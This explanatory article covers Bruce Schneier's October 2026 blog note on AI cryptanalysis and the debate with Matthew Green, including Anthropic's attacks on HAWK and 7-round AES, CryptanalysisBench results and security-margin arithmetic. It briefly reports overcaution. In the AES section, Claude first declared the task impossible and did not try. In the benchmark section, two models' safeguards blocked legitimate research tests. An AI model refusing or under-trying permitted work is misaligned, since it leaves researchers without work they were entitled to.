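# Bruce Schneier's "The Future of AI Cryptanalysis" and the debate over AI and encryption

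## What did Schneier write, and what do his terms mean?

"The Future of AI Cryptanalysis" is a four-sentence note that the American security writer Bruce Schneier posted on his blog, *Schneier on Security*, on 14 October 2026. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and signature schemes without the key, and AI systems began to produce publishable work in it in the summer of 2026. The note is part of a debate among cryptographers about how far AI cryptanalysis will advance, and whether the ciphers that protect web traffic, payments and private messages have a large enough safety margin.

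*The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) takes less than a minute to read. It begins with what Schneier calls a "rather pessimistic" series of posts by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the potential for AI to "vastly outperform humans in cryptanalysis of both symmetric and public-key ciphers". Schneier links to three of them, which Green posted on X between 7 and 9 October. He is more optimistic than Green, and his one-line explanation is that he has "stronger faith in the over-engineering cryptographers tend to do". He ends by saying that he is trying to write about the matter in more detail.

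That is the whole post, which includes no examples or numbers and doesn't name a cipher. It is a short note, though people have described it as an essay. Schneier (2026) reprinted it the next day in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, as item 21 of 22. His index of the year's essays, *Essays* (2026), did not list it as of late October.

The longer version had not appeared by early December 2026, but Schneier returned to the subject several times. On 15 October, in *Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort* (2026), he commented on Green's estimate of how much work people have put into attacking various public-key systems. He set out his views at more length on 30 November in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026). *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), posted on 3 December, was his reaction to a US government warning. On 6 December he gave a radio interview to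 NPR, which Contreras, Aslam and Levitt (2026) published as *Worries swirl that encryption could be compromised. How urgent is the problem?* He presented none of these as the promised write-up, though the November post comes closest.

The October position rests on one reason, which is that ciphers are over-engineered. Schneier means, roughly, that designers make a cipher stronger than the best known attack requires. The surplus is usually called the security margin. Because this is a claim about ciphers, not about how good AI will become at attacking them, Schneier could accept Green's entire forecast and still be more optimistic than Green, provided the margin is more than a superhuman cryptanalyst can use up. Whether it is that large is the hard question. Within three hours of the post, a reader asked in the comments whether such a margin protects only against incremental improvements or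 also against an attack idea that nobody has had yet.

### Schneier and Green

Schneier is a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School and also teaches at the University of Toronto's Munk School. He became known for *Applied Cryptography*, a 1990s bestseller that collected the academic work of the time in a form programmers could follow. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, he recalls a former employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, telling him that cryptographers there kept the book by their desks and could consult it but not cite it. He also designed the cipher Blowfish in 1993 and later, with colleagues, Twofish, one of the five finalists in the competition that produced today's standard cipher, AES. This work gave him practical experience of over-engineering, although most of his recent essays are about AI, politics and surveillance.

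Green is a cryptographer and professor at Johns Hopkins University. He has designed and analysed cryptographic systems for wireless networks, payments and digital content protection, and he researches how cryptography can protect users' privacy. He also writes a widely read blog on cryptographic engineering. In July, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), he warned that specialists in the areas he was discussing would probably disagree with him.

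### Keys, ciphers and signatures

A cipher turns readable text into text that looks random, and back again. How it does this depends on a key, which is a long number. Designers assume that an attacker knows the whole method but not the key. Modern ciphers are fully public, so anyone can try to break them, and years of failed attempts are most of the evidence that a cipher is secure.

The alternative went badly in the 1970s. In *Entries Tagged "cryptography"*, the archive of his posts on the subject, Schneier (2026) reviews the memoirs of Fred Kinch, who sold encryption machines to governments for the American company Datotek. Neither Kinch nor his customers could tell whether the machines were secure. According to Schneier, Kinch got his export licence only because the NSA could break them.

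In a symmetric cipher, both parties share a single secret key. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. It divides text into blocks of 128 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1) and scrambles each block in repeated passes called rounds. Each round substitutes bytes using a fixed table, moves them around, mixes them together and blends in material derived from the key. A single round is easy to undo. After a few, a change to one bit of the input affects the whole block, and the equations that connect input, output and key become extremely complicated. AES with a 128-bit key, or AES-128, has 10 rounds; with a 256-bit key it has 14. Cryptanalysts commonly start by attacking a reduced-round version, which has fewer rounds than the full cipher, and then try to break versions with more rounds.

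Symmetric ciphers are fast, but two parties who have never met, such as a browser and a shop's web server, must first agree on a secret key while eavesdroppers listen to everything they send. Public-key systems make this possible by giving each user a pair of mathematically related keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Working out the private key from the public one would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

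The same kind of mathematics is used for digital signatures. The owner of a private key computes a signature on a document, and anyone with the public key can check it, but cannot produce one without the private key. Because signatures prove origin, phones check them to confirm that a software update is genuine, and browsers check them to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website.

An ordinary visit to a website uses all of this. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the browser checks with a digital signature that it is talking to the authentic site, and a symmetric cipher then encrypts the traffic. Between these steps, the two machines use public-key methods to agree on the cipher's key. The damage from an attack depends on which part it breaks. An attacker who can break the key agreement can read the session, even one recorded years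 earlier. An attacker who can forge signatures can impersonate a bank or send out a malicious software update, but cannot read old messages that way. A break of AES would expose the data directly, even if the public-key part were secure.

### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits. A system has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^*n* operations. For a symmetric cipher with no known weakness, the best known attack is to try every key, so a 128-bit key gives 128 bits of security.

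The number of keys is then 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker can test 10^18 of them every second. This is generous, because the largest supercomputers do about 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and testing one key takes many operations. A full search would still take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. On average, the attacker would find the key in half that time.

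The scale is easy to misread, because the numbers look close together when the quantities behind them are not. At the same 10^18 operations a second:

| Bits of security | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 18 seconds |
| 81 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 28 days |
| 108 | 3.2 × 10^32 | 10 million years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 trillion years |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^51 years |

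An attack that takes 20 bits off the security of a 128-bit system cuts the attacker's work by a factor of about a million, but the job is still impossible. If the attack took off another 27 bits, a very rich attacker could finish in a month.

In public-key systems, a key's length in bits is greater than its bits of security, because attackers have better methods than trying every key. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key gives about 128 bits of security against the attacks in the open literature as of October 2026, and a 2,048-bit RSA key gives only about 112. These ratings are based on the best known attack and don't prove that no better one exists. A new mathematical method can suddenly lower the security of existing keys.

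### RSA, elliptic curves and lattices

Three families of public-key system recur in the debate. RSA, from the 1970s, relies on factoring, because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a problem about points on a curve. Given a starting point and a secret whole number, a computer can quickly jump along the curve that many times, but someone who sees only the start and the finish cannot feasibly work out the number of jumps. P-256 and Curve25519 are the common 256-bit curves. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, such as finding the grid point nearest a given spot. This is trivial on a sheet of paper but appears to be very hard in several hundred dimensions without a specially convenient description of the grid, which serves as the private key.

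"Appears" is the right word for all three problems, because nobody has proved that any of them is hard. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption "shaky". He is right that they are assumptions, but "shaky" is a strong word for factoring, given how long mathematicians have worked on it.

RSA and elliptic curves can also be broken by a known method, but it needs a larger quantum computer than any yet built. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine, which computes with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could factor numbers and solve the elliptic-curve problem efficiently. Longer keys would help little. Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable. The best general quantum method for searching through keys, due to Lov Grover, takes roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, so a 128-bit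 key would be about as strong as a 64-bit key is against an ordinary search. The remedy is to use a 256-bit key, which would still be about as strong as a 128-bit key is now.

For public-key systems, the remedy was to change the mathematics. After running a long public competition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the first post-quantum standards, meant to resist quantum computers, in August 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use structured lattices, which are grids with extra algebraic regularity that keeps keys short and computation fast. That regularity might also help an attacker, a concern cryptographers had long before AI was involved. The change is needed before any large quantum computer exists because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once the machine arrives.

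The changeover was well under way when the argument about AI began. In July, Green wrote of "a historic transition" away from RSA and elliptic curves (excerpted in Willison, 2026). In August, when Python's main cryptography library gained ML-KEM and ML-DSA, Schneier told readers the reason to switch now was that "there's no emergency".

Some systems use a hybrid, which combines an old scheme with a new one and stays secure as long as either of them does. The messaging app Signal introduced such a design in October 2025. It mixes a key from a classical exchange with one from ML-KEM to produce the key that encrypts the message, so an eavesdropper would have to break both schemes.

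### Academic and practical breaks

Much of the public confusion about cryptanalysis comes from the word "break", which specialists use for results with very different consequences. An academic break is any attack that takes less work than the system was designed to require, even if nobody could ever carry it out. A practical break is an attack that someone would have the resources to run against real traffic or real signatures. Schneier made this distinction first in his thoughts on the November rumours of an AI breakthrough, writing that a publishable result can be a "bombshell to the field" and still leave operational traffic as safe as it was.

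HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, is a good example. Anthropic's researchers attacked it in July with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) reports in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the attack lowers the estimated strength of HAWK-512 from its target of 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81. That shortfall means HAWK-512 is broken in the academic sense. Nobody can run the attack at 108 bits, but the table above suggests that a state with an exceptional computer might begin to consider it at 81, so the uncertainty in the estimate matters more than the headline. A toy version, HAWK-256, has a nominal 64 bits and is breakable in practice. No one was relying on HAWK, since it was still a candidate for standardisation.

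The other result from that July is an improved attack on a version of AES-128 cut down to 7 rounds. The real cipher has 10, so the attack doesn't break anything in use. At least on paper, an attack on 7 rounds can beat trying every key, which leaves the other 3 as the security margin. Aumasson sees no threat to AES in the result.

Cost is only part of what makes a break practical. In September Schneier reviewed press reports of a "new" attack on RSA, in which researchers forged signatures for 1,024-bit RSA using 1,380 processor-core-years over five months. That is affordable for a company or a government. But the attack does not recover the private key, and the underlying idea dates from 2007. It works only on signatures computed without the formatting, or padding, that RSA normally gets in practice, so almost no deployed system was affected. The practical importance of any announced break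 also depends on what the attacker gains (the key, one forged signature, some faint statistical trace), what conditions the attack needs, and whether it applies to the full cipher at full key size.

### Flaws in algorithms and flaws in software

A cipher is an algorithm, a precise mathematical procedure. Somebody then has to write it as a program, and the program can contain mistakes even when the algorithm is sound. In practice, encryption has usually failed because of these implementation flaws.

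Schneier's archive contains another example. Researchers searched a huge collection of public RSA keys from the internet and found some that contained regular blocks of zeros. One pattern appeared in certificates issued to several large organisations, including Yahoo and Verizon. The other came from CompleteFTP, a file-transfer product whose versions from December 2016 to March 2019 generated weak RSA keys. An attacker can break these keys because the software did not choose its numbers randomly enough, which is not evidence of a weakness in RSA itself. Schneier speculated that somebody might have planted the flaw on purpose.

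Software can also leak secrets while computing the right answer. If a program takes slightly longer for some keys than for others, an observer who times it precisely can learn something about the key. This is called a side channel, and fast implementations of AES have had them. Clive Robinson, a frequent commenter on the blog, raised this problem under the October note. He said he was more pessimistic than Green because cryptographic systems are "way way more than algorithms", and that he worried about cheap devices such as smart meters, which stay in place for decades running whatever code they shipped with.

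He has a point about security in general, but the October dispute is about algorithms, which are harder to fix than code. A vendor can fix faulty code with an update and, where necessary, new keys, and correct implementations are unaffected. A flaw in an algorithm affects even correct implementations, so users worldwide have to agree on a replacement and install it. The distinction also matters for judging AI. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared collections of code that programs use for encryption. Those vulnerabilities were programmers' errors. In July, Anthropic announced that the model had found mathematical weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

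### What Schneier thought in June

Four months before the note, Schneier published a view of the whole subject that helps to explain his optimism. For its twentieth anniversary, the trade publication Dark Reading asked five contributors to look back at one of their old pieces. Schneier chose his June 2010 column, "The Failure of Cryptography to Secure Modern Networks", in which he argued that cryptography is poorly suited to the main problems of network security, such as denial-of-service attacks, defaced websites, stolen card numbers and worms. By his own account, he had been saying so since 2000.

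In the first half of his reflection, Schneier argues that mathematics favours the defender. Adding one bit to a key adds almost nothing to the defender's work and doubles the attacker's. By his rough estimate, doubling the key's length at most doubles the defender's work, while the attacker's grows exponentially. AES fits this pattern. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key means 14 rounds instead of 10, or 40 per cent more computation, and multiplies the time for a full search by 2^128. In the second half, he argues that everything around the mathematics is fragile. He had written in 2016 that "Math has no agency" and that "it can't actually secure anything." Cryptography has to become software, run on hardware under an operating system, connect to a network and depend on people to configure it, and each step brings vulnerabilities. Attack and defence are much more evenly matched there, and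 the advantage can change sides overnight.

The first half is an older and fuller statement of the belief he expressed in October, but it doesn't fully account for AI cryptanalysis. The calculation about key lengths applies to an attacker who tries keys one after another, and a cryptanalyst looks for a shortcut. If the shortcut only reduces the exponent, the defender keeps the advantage but loses some efficiency. Green pointed out that the attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so doubling the key sizes could in theory repair the scheme, but that this would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the whole reason to use it. If the shortcut means the attack no longer takes exponential time, as with Shor's method against RSA on a quantum computer, longer keys stop being a defence. Schneier's asymmetry holds as long as the attacks that AI finds only reduce the exponent.

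Schneier wrote only briefly about AI itself in Dark Reading on 1 June 2026. "AI isn't advancing cryptography", he wrote, "but it's changing cybersecurity", and he credited it with a superhuman ability to find software vulnerabilities and write programs that exploit them. The claim about cryptography soon looked out of date, because Anthropic announced its attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES eight weeks later, on 28 July. Schneier was still sceptical of AI's mathematical ability in late August, when he and the mathematician Kasra Rafi argued in the Guardian that the models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". By 30 November he was writing about "superhuman mathematical research techniques" and which algorithms were easier targets for them.

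## What had AI done against ciphers before the post?

On 28 July 2026, eleven weeks before Schneier's note, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other sped up an old attack on 7-round AES-128. Each took about a week and, by Anthropic's estimate, roughly $100,000 of model usage. When Green and Schneier disagreed in October, these attacks were the strongest published evidence of what AI could do in cryptanalysis. The HAWK attack weakened its target far more and is much easier to check.

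### HAWK

HAWK was submitted in response to NIST's 2022 call for additional signature schemes that could resist quantum computers. It uses lattices but relies on a less familiar problem than ML-DSA does, in which the attacker is given two descriptions of the same grid and has to find the transformation that turns one into the other. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to the third round, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). But NIST wrote that a primary challenge for HAWK and one other scheme would be "a more complete understanding of their relatively novel security assumptions", a line that John Preuß Mattsson quoted on NIST's mailing list in the thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

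Human researchers had already come close to the attack. In 2024 one team found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that broke the scheme's original security assumption, and the designers amended the assumption to allow for it. Then van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry could recover keys with at least a quadratic speed-up, which would halve the bits of security. Van Gent and Pulles, who is one of HAWK's designers, took this result as grounds for confidence in the amended assumption. Nobody had shown that an attacker could find such a symmetry until Mythos Preview found one that worked. It needed no fundamentally new mathematics, which is what worried Green.

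The work took about 60 hours, including checking. Several copies of the model ran as agents (programs that plan and carry out a task over many steps) in a closed computing environment, with mathematical software and access to the published literature. The agents, which could message one another, nearly missed the key idea because one of them dismissed it too early as infeasible. A second agent found a way to exploit it, and the two exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack was sound. The person running the agents knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for verification.

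HAWK comes in three sizes. Anthropic gives the figures for the smallest, a test version not meant for deployment. For the other two, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates how many gates, or elementary logic operations, key recovery would take.

| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (test version) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
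| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10^31 times |

The attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem that the attacker has to solve. Key strength in bits falls by 28 per cent for HAWK-512 and 41 per cent for the test version, so Anthropic is a little loose in describing this as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The speculative estimate of 81 bits for HAWK-512, which Aumasson took from an appendix to the paper, would be much closer to a halving.

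The HAWK-512 figures also bear on Schneier's faith in over-engineering. The scheme's target was 128 bits, and before July the estimated cost of breaking it was 2^150 gates. Testing a single key takes many gates, so in consistent units the surplus over the target was smaller than 22 bits and the present shortfall is larger than 20. HAWK-512 still had some security margin, and one new idea more than eliminated it. HAWK is not a good stand-in for AES, though, because it was a young scheme on a young assumption and its designers deliberately kept it lean.

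There is little doubt that the attack works. Anthropic released the code, so anyone can run it on the test version, and The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, gives the expected running time as about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, weeks before it posted the result to NIST's public mailing list on the day of the announcement. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next morning, roughly 17 hours after the post. The entry for HAWK in NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal.

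Nobody could run the attack against the two larger versions, but withdrawing HAWK was reasonable because the longer keys needed to repair it would have removed much of its efficiency. The withdrawal was also fairly ordinary. Several candidates failed during the competition that produced ML-KEM and ML-DSA, including SIKE, which was completely broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. NIST holds these competitions to find weak schemes before anyone depends on them.

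The attack does not work against Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, or against the other candidates, and it does not weaken lattice cryptography in general. Anthropic's later work produced a theoretical quantum attack on the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the current standards remain secure, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026).

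### Seven rounds of AES

AES is the most studied block cipher in existence and has had far more scrutiny than HAWK. In the first runs, Claude mostly explained why there was nothing to find. An Anthropic researcher, who had built the software that let Claude propose ideas and test them by experiment, replied that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and so don't try. Claude then rewrote its own working setup to search for new ideas, and found some that helped against 6 rounds of AES. The researcher asked why it was not attacking 7 rounds.

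Over the next three days, Claude generated several hundred million tokens (words or parts of words), while the researcher sent only three substantive messages. The first told Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, the second told it not to switch to another cipher, and the third repeated that the aim was a hard finding and not "low hanging fruit". The central idea appeared after those three days. Claude spent a few more days refining it, bringing its total output to a billion tokens.

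Anthropic calls this almost entirely autonomous, which seems fair for the mathematics, since none of the three messages contained any. But the researcher chose the target and refused to let the model give up on it. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) similarly says that the model did not decide by itself to study AES or to publish anything, and that the two researchers who signed the paper are responsible for it. So in the summer of 2026, a model could do original cryptanalysis, but someone still had to insist that it try.

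The researchers, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, set out to improve a 2013 attack that takes time equivalent to 2^99 encryptions. Their paper, *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, reports that the new version takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster. At the generous rate of 10^18 operations a second used in the table of bit strengths above, the computing time falls from about 20,000 years to between 24 and 100 years.

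That makes the attack sound closer to practical than it is, because computing time is only one of its requirements. The attacker must also persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice under the same key, as many as in the old version. At the same 10^18 a second, that would take the victim 1.3 million years. Cryptographers list time, data and memory separately because an attack can improve on one without improving on the others. A variant from 2016, treated as the best known 7-round attack in an AI cryptanalysis benchmark, takes the older 2^99 time but needs only 2^97 messages, so the July result did not improve the record for data.

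Checking the result took longer than finding it. Nobody can run an attack of this size, so Nasr and Carlini, who are not specialists in cryptography, spent several hundred hours over nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right. They proved that the correct key would always pass the attack's test. They also proved that wrong keys would almost always fail, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and confirmed this by checking every possibility in small cases. They then ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. Trying all 17 million keys would have been much faster, so the run was useful only for testing that the parts of the attack worked together. Finally, they timed the basic operations of the old and new attacks on a real machine to check the claimed speed-up.

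This is good evidence, though of a different kind from the HAWK code, which recovers an actual key. It also shows a practical limit on AI cryptanalysis as of July. Anthropic said it was reaching the limits of its own knowledge and had spent most of its time over the previous months on verification. It expected academic cryptographers to have the same trouble soon.

The best attack on all 10 rounds of AES-128, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key, and the July work does not improve on it. Reduced-round results still interest cryptographers because a technique that works on 7 rounds might one day extend to more, and because the computation needed to attack shorter versions gives some idea of how quickly the difficulty grows. For AES it grows very quickly, from about 2^16 operations at 5 rounds to 2^40 at 6 and roughly 2^100 at 7. Cryptographers also need these attacks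 to determine how many rounds the known methods can break, and therefore how large the security margin is.

Progress on 7 rounds had also been slow. The first attack on 7-round AES-128 that was faster than trying every key came in 2010 and took 2^116 time. The 2013 attack cut that to 2^99 and remained the best of its kind for 13 years. Aumasson was not surprised by the July result but thought it noteworthy, because new results on AES are rare however people find them.

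Anthropic then tried the model on other ciphers, and some of the early gains were proportionally much larger. LEA is a cipher for small, low-power devices, with 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another finalist in the AES competition, where the published work needed more than 2^70 message pairs. The improvements on the Salsa20 cipher and on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, were less than tenfold. Anthropic had not finished studying these results when it announced them, and none affects a full cipher. LEA has had less attention than AES, and the gain there was far bigger, as one would expect if the model does best on ciphers that researchers have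 studied less.

### CryptanalysisBench

Two successes at $100,000 each are little evidence of how often a model succeeds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published the same month, measures this with 191 tasks, each built around one cryptographic scheme. The team, which includes Nasr and Carlini, comes from ETH Zurich, Anthropic, Tel Aviv University, the University of Haifa and the Technical University of Berlin. Most of the schemes are past entrants in four NIST competitions, so they are real designs, and any weaknesses in them are unintentional.

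The tasks fall into two groups. In 49 of them, the scheme has a known practical break. In the other 142, the authors knew of no practical attack, or only of attacks too slow to qualify for the first group. They tested these schemes at full strength and in easy, medium and hard scaled-down versions. A challenge set adds seven well-known ciphers, including 7-round AES, each cut down until the best published attack is valid but needs too much computation to run.

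The model gets the scheme's source code and a working computer, while a separate machine holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The model has two hours to write a program that attacks the scheme, for example by recovering the key or forging a message. An automatic grader then runs the program against fresh secrets. If the attack is a yes-or-no guess, it must be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Each model gets two tries at each task and needs to succeed only once.

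| Model | Known practical break (of 49) | No known practical attack, broken in at least one version (of 142) | Share broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 47 | 75 | 15.6% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because few of the breaks exposed a real flaw in a scheme's design. In the two-hour runs, the five models between them broke 14 of the supposedly unbroken schemes at full strength. Ten of those fell to bugs in the designers' submitted sample code, two to gaps in the written specification, and two to design flaws. One of the flawed designs was SpoC, an entrant in NIST's competition for lightweight encryption. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover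 its full 128-bit key from two queries. The other was KINDI, a post-quantum scheme whose published security proof contained an error that Mythos 5 exposed. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before. Neither scheme won its competition, but both had been open to expert review for years.

Most of the other successes were against scaled-down versions of ciphers. Twofish, which Schneier helped to design, was one of the few schemes that Mythos 5 broke even in the hard version. The scaled-down versions are severely reduced, and the authors don't expect such attacks to work on the full ciphers.

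High scores on the 49 known breaks could partly reflect memory, since the attacks are public and old. The researchers tested this with AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose best attack came out in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. They gave six models, the five above and Claude Opus 4.7, varying amounts of data. Four recovered the secret in at least one setting, using simpler methods of their own, but only with at least twice the data that the human attack needs. None rediscovered the human attack's central method. This is only one case, but it suggests that in short runs the models were good at applying standard tools and weaker at inventing new ones.

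The main caveat may be that the runs were short. Given sixteen hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke SIKE after 8.9 hours and solved all but two of the 49 tasks. For most of the additional tasks, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run but had run out of time to write or run the attack. The HAWK attack took 60 hours with a team of agents, and the AES attack took longer. The benchmark therefore probably understates what a laboratory can get from the same model if it spends heavily on one target. It also counts only attacks that run, so it excludes results like the one on AES.

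Models improved quickly across generations. Of the 49 known breaks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 9, Opus 4.6 managed 30 and Mythos 5 managed 42. No scores for newer models appear to have come out by early December 2026. Fluri and colleagues wanted to include GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but those models' safeguards blocked the tests. Similar safeguards could make it hard for outsiders to test later models.

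Schneier wrote about the benchmark in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) on the day Anthropic announced its attacks. The post is mostly the paper's abstract. He adds that Anthropic found the weaknesses in HAWK and reduced-round AES by using the benchmark to test Mythos Preview. This does not match Anthropic's account, which describes two separate research projects and a benchmark that it helped build so that others could continue the work. Schneier wrote of the findings, "Still early results, but this is definitely something to watch."

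### Factoring records and faulty code

AI also contributed to cryptanalysis in less inventive ways. In September, AI coding agents helped factor an RSA challenge number of 862 bits and, sixteen days later, one of 896 bits. Both were records, but the RSA keys that protect real systems have 2,048 bits. Birch (2026) points out in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that this involved no new mathematics. The agents rewrote an existing algorithm to run on many graphics processors. Researchers at Meta have spent several years training specialised models to attack the lattice problem behind ML-KEM. Their attacks keep improving but work only on simplified versions of the problem, and the researchers say the standards are not under threat.

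In a survey dated 22 October, a week after Schneier's note, Birch found nothing in widespread use that AI had broken mathematically. But the start-up AISLE had used AI to find bugs in OpenSSL, the library that secures much of the world's internet traffic. AISLE found all twelve of the vulnerabilities fixed in OpenSSL's January release, some of them in code dating from 1998.

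## Why does Matthew Green expect AI to outdo human cryptanalysts?

In July 2026, Green was fairly optimistic about AI cryptanalysis. He thought people had done too little work on the problems behind public-key systems, which left AI plenty to find, but that AI was arriving at a good time. By October, Schneier was calling Green's posts "rather pessimistic". Schneier linked to the posts without quoting them, and his one-sentence summary leaves out how far Green expects AI to get and how soon. A study Green put online that month is a better guide to his thinking at the time. It is meant to measure how hard people have looked for attacks on each public-key problem.

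### Green's view in July

Green published his comments on 29 July, the day after Anthropic announced its attacks on HAWK and 7-round AES. The HAWK attack concerned him because it used tools that specialists already knew. When he asked Claude about this, it called it "a little embarrassing for the field". If familiar methods could defeat a scheme that had survived two years of expert review, nobody had pushed those methods hard enough, and other schemes might be in the same position.

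Green saw more promise for AI in attacking public-key cryptography than symmetric ciphers, which he described as "messy and robust". Public-key systems need clean mathematical problems with hidden solutions, and he thought too few people had worked on these problems. He saw "fertile ground" for AI in areas such as lattices and code-based cryptography, which hides a message behind deliberate errors that only the key's owner can efficiently remove.

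Green saw the timing as good news. The world is moving to new public-key algorithms and NIST is still choosing some of them, so an attacker who finds a flaw in a candidate helps everyone, and the candidates that survive deserve more trust. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argued in December that stress-testing strengthens cryptography (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The argument applies better to HAWK, which nobody used, than to ML-KEM, which Signal had already built into its messaging.

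Green allowed for one exception, in which AI might undermine all the hard problems together. He called this living in "Minicrypt", a term from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described several worlds that mathematics might permit. In Minicrypt, symmetric ciphers and some digital signatures work, but public-key encryption is impossible, so adopting a new standard would not help. Two strangers could not agree on a secret key over an open line and would have to share one in advance, as embassies did before the 1970s.

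Green doubted lattices before the HAWK attack. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, he had already made a public bet with the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda about whether ML-KEM-768, the middle size of the lattice standard, or X25519, the usual key exchange on Curve25519, will break first by the end of 2040. Green bet that mathematical attacks will break ML-KEM-768 first, and Valsorda bet that quantum computers will break X25519 first. The stake is a $5,000 donation to charity, with a further $1,000 on whether ML-KEM-768 will drop below 128 bits of security. Attacks that use side channels or software bugs don't count.

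Green compared working with the models to wading in a pond where the ground drops away sharply, because they were helpful up to a certain point and no help beyond it. He said an expert could still find that point easily, but it was moving, and he had seen measurable progress in five months with no sign of a ceiling. He was "not panicked", but he wondered who would review all the new results.

### The mathematics of the summer and autumn

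Over the following weeks, AI systems solved problems in pure mathematics that had defeated people for decades. Pimpale opened his September essay on encryption with three examples:

- Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerned maps built from polynomials, and held that a simple test on such a map guarantees that another polynomial map can undo it.
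- OpenAI announced a list of ten problems that its Astra model had solved or made significant progress on.
- An unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

None of these involves ciphers. They caused worry about encryption because people believe factoring is hard for much the same reason they believed Navier–Stokes was hard, which is that very good people had tried for a long time. Once AI has solved a few problems of that kind, decades of failed attempts are weaker evidence that a problem is hard. A reader commenting on Schneier's October note wrote that if AI can solve Navier–Stokes, it can "probably do this".

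That inference overlooks a difference between mathematical conjectures and cryptanalysis. An AI system can settle a conjecture by proving it or by refuting it, as a counterexample did with the Jacobian conjecture. A cryptanalyst succeeds only if a fast attack exists. If factoring is hard, no AI system will find a fast method for ordinary computers. At most, it could prove that none exists, which would be good news for RSA. The autumn's results are therefore good evidence that AI will find hard-to-spot attacks where they exist, but little evidence of whether they do.

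On the other hand, breaking a public-key system may take a smaller discovery than a proof that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, explains that the security of public-key encryption does not rest on that question alone. Factoring could turn out to be easy even if P does not equal NP, so an attacker needs only a good algorithm for that one rather special problem.

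By early October, people well outside cryptography were worried too. Bryan (2026), a philosopher of physics who says he is no number theorist, posted *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?* on 3 October, four days before the first of the Green posts that Schneier linked to. He found the whole system "remarkably precarious" now that language models were being applied to it, and thought some schemes might already be broken.

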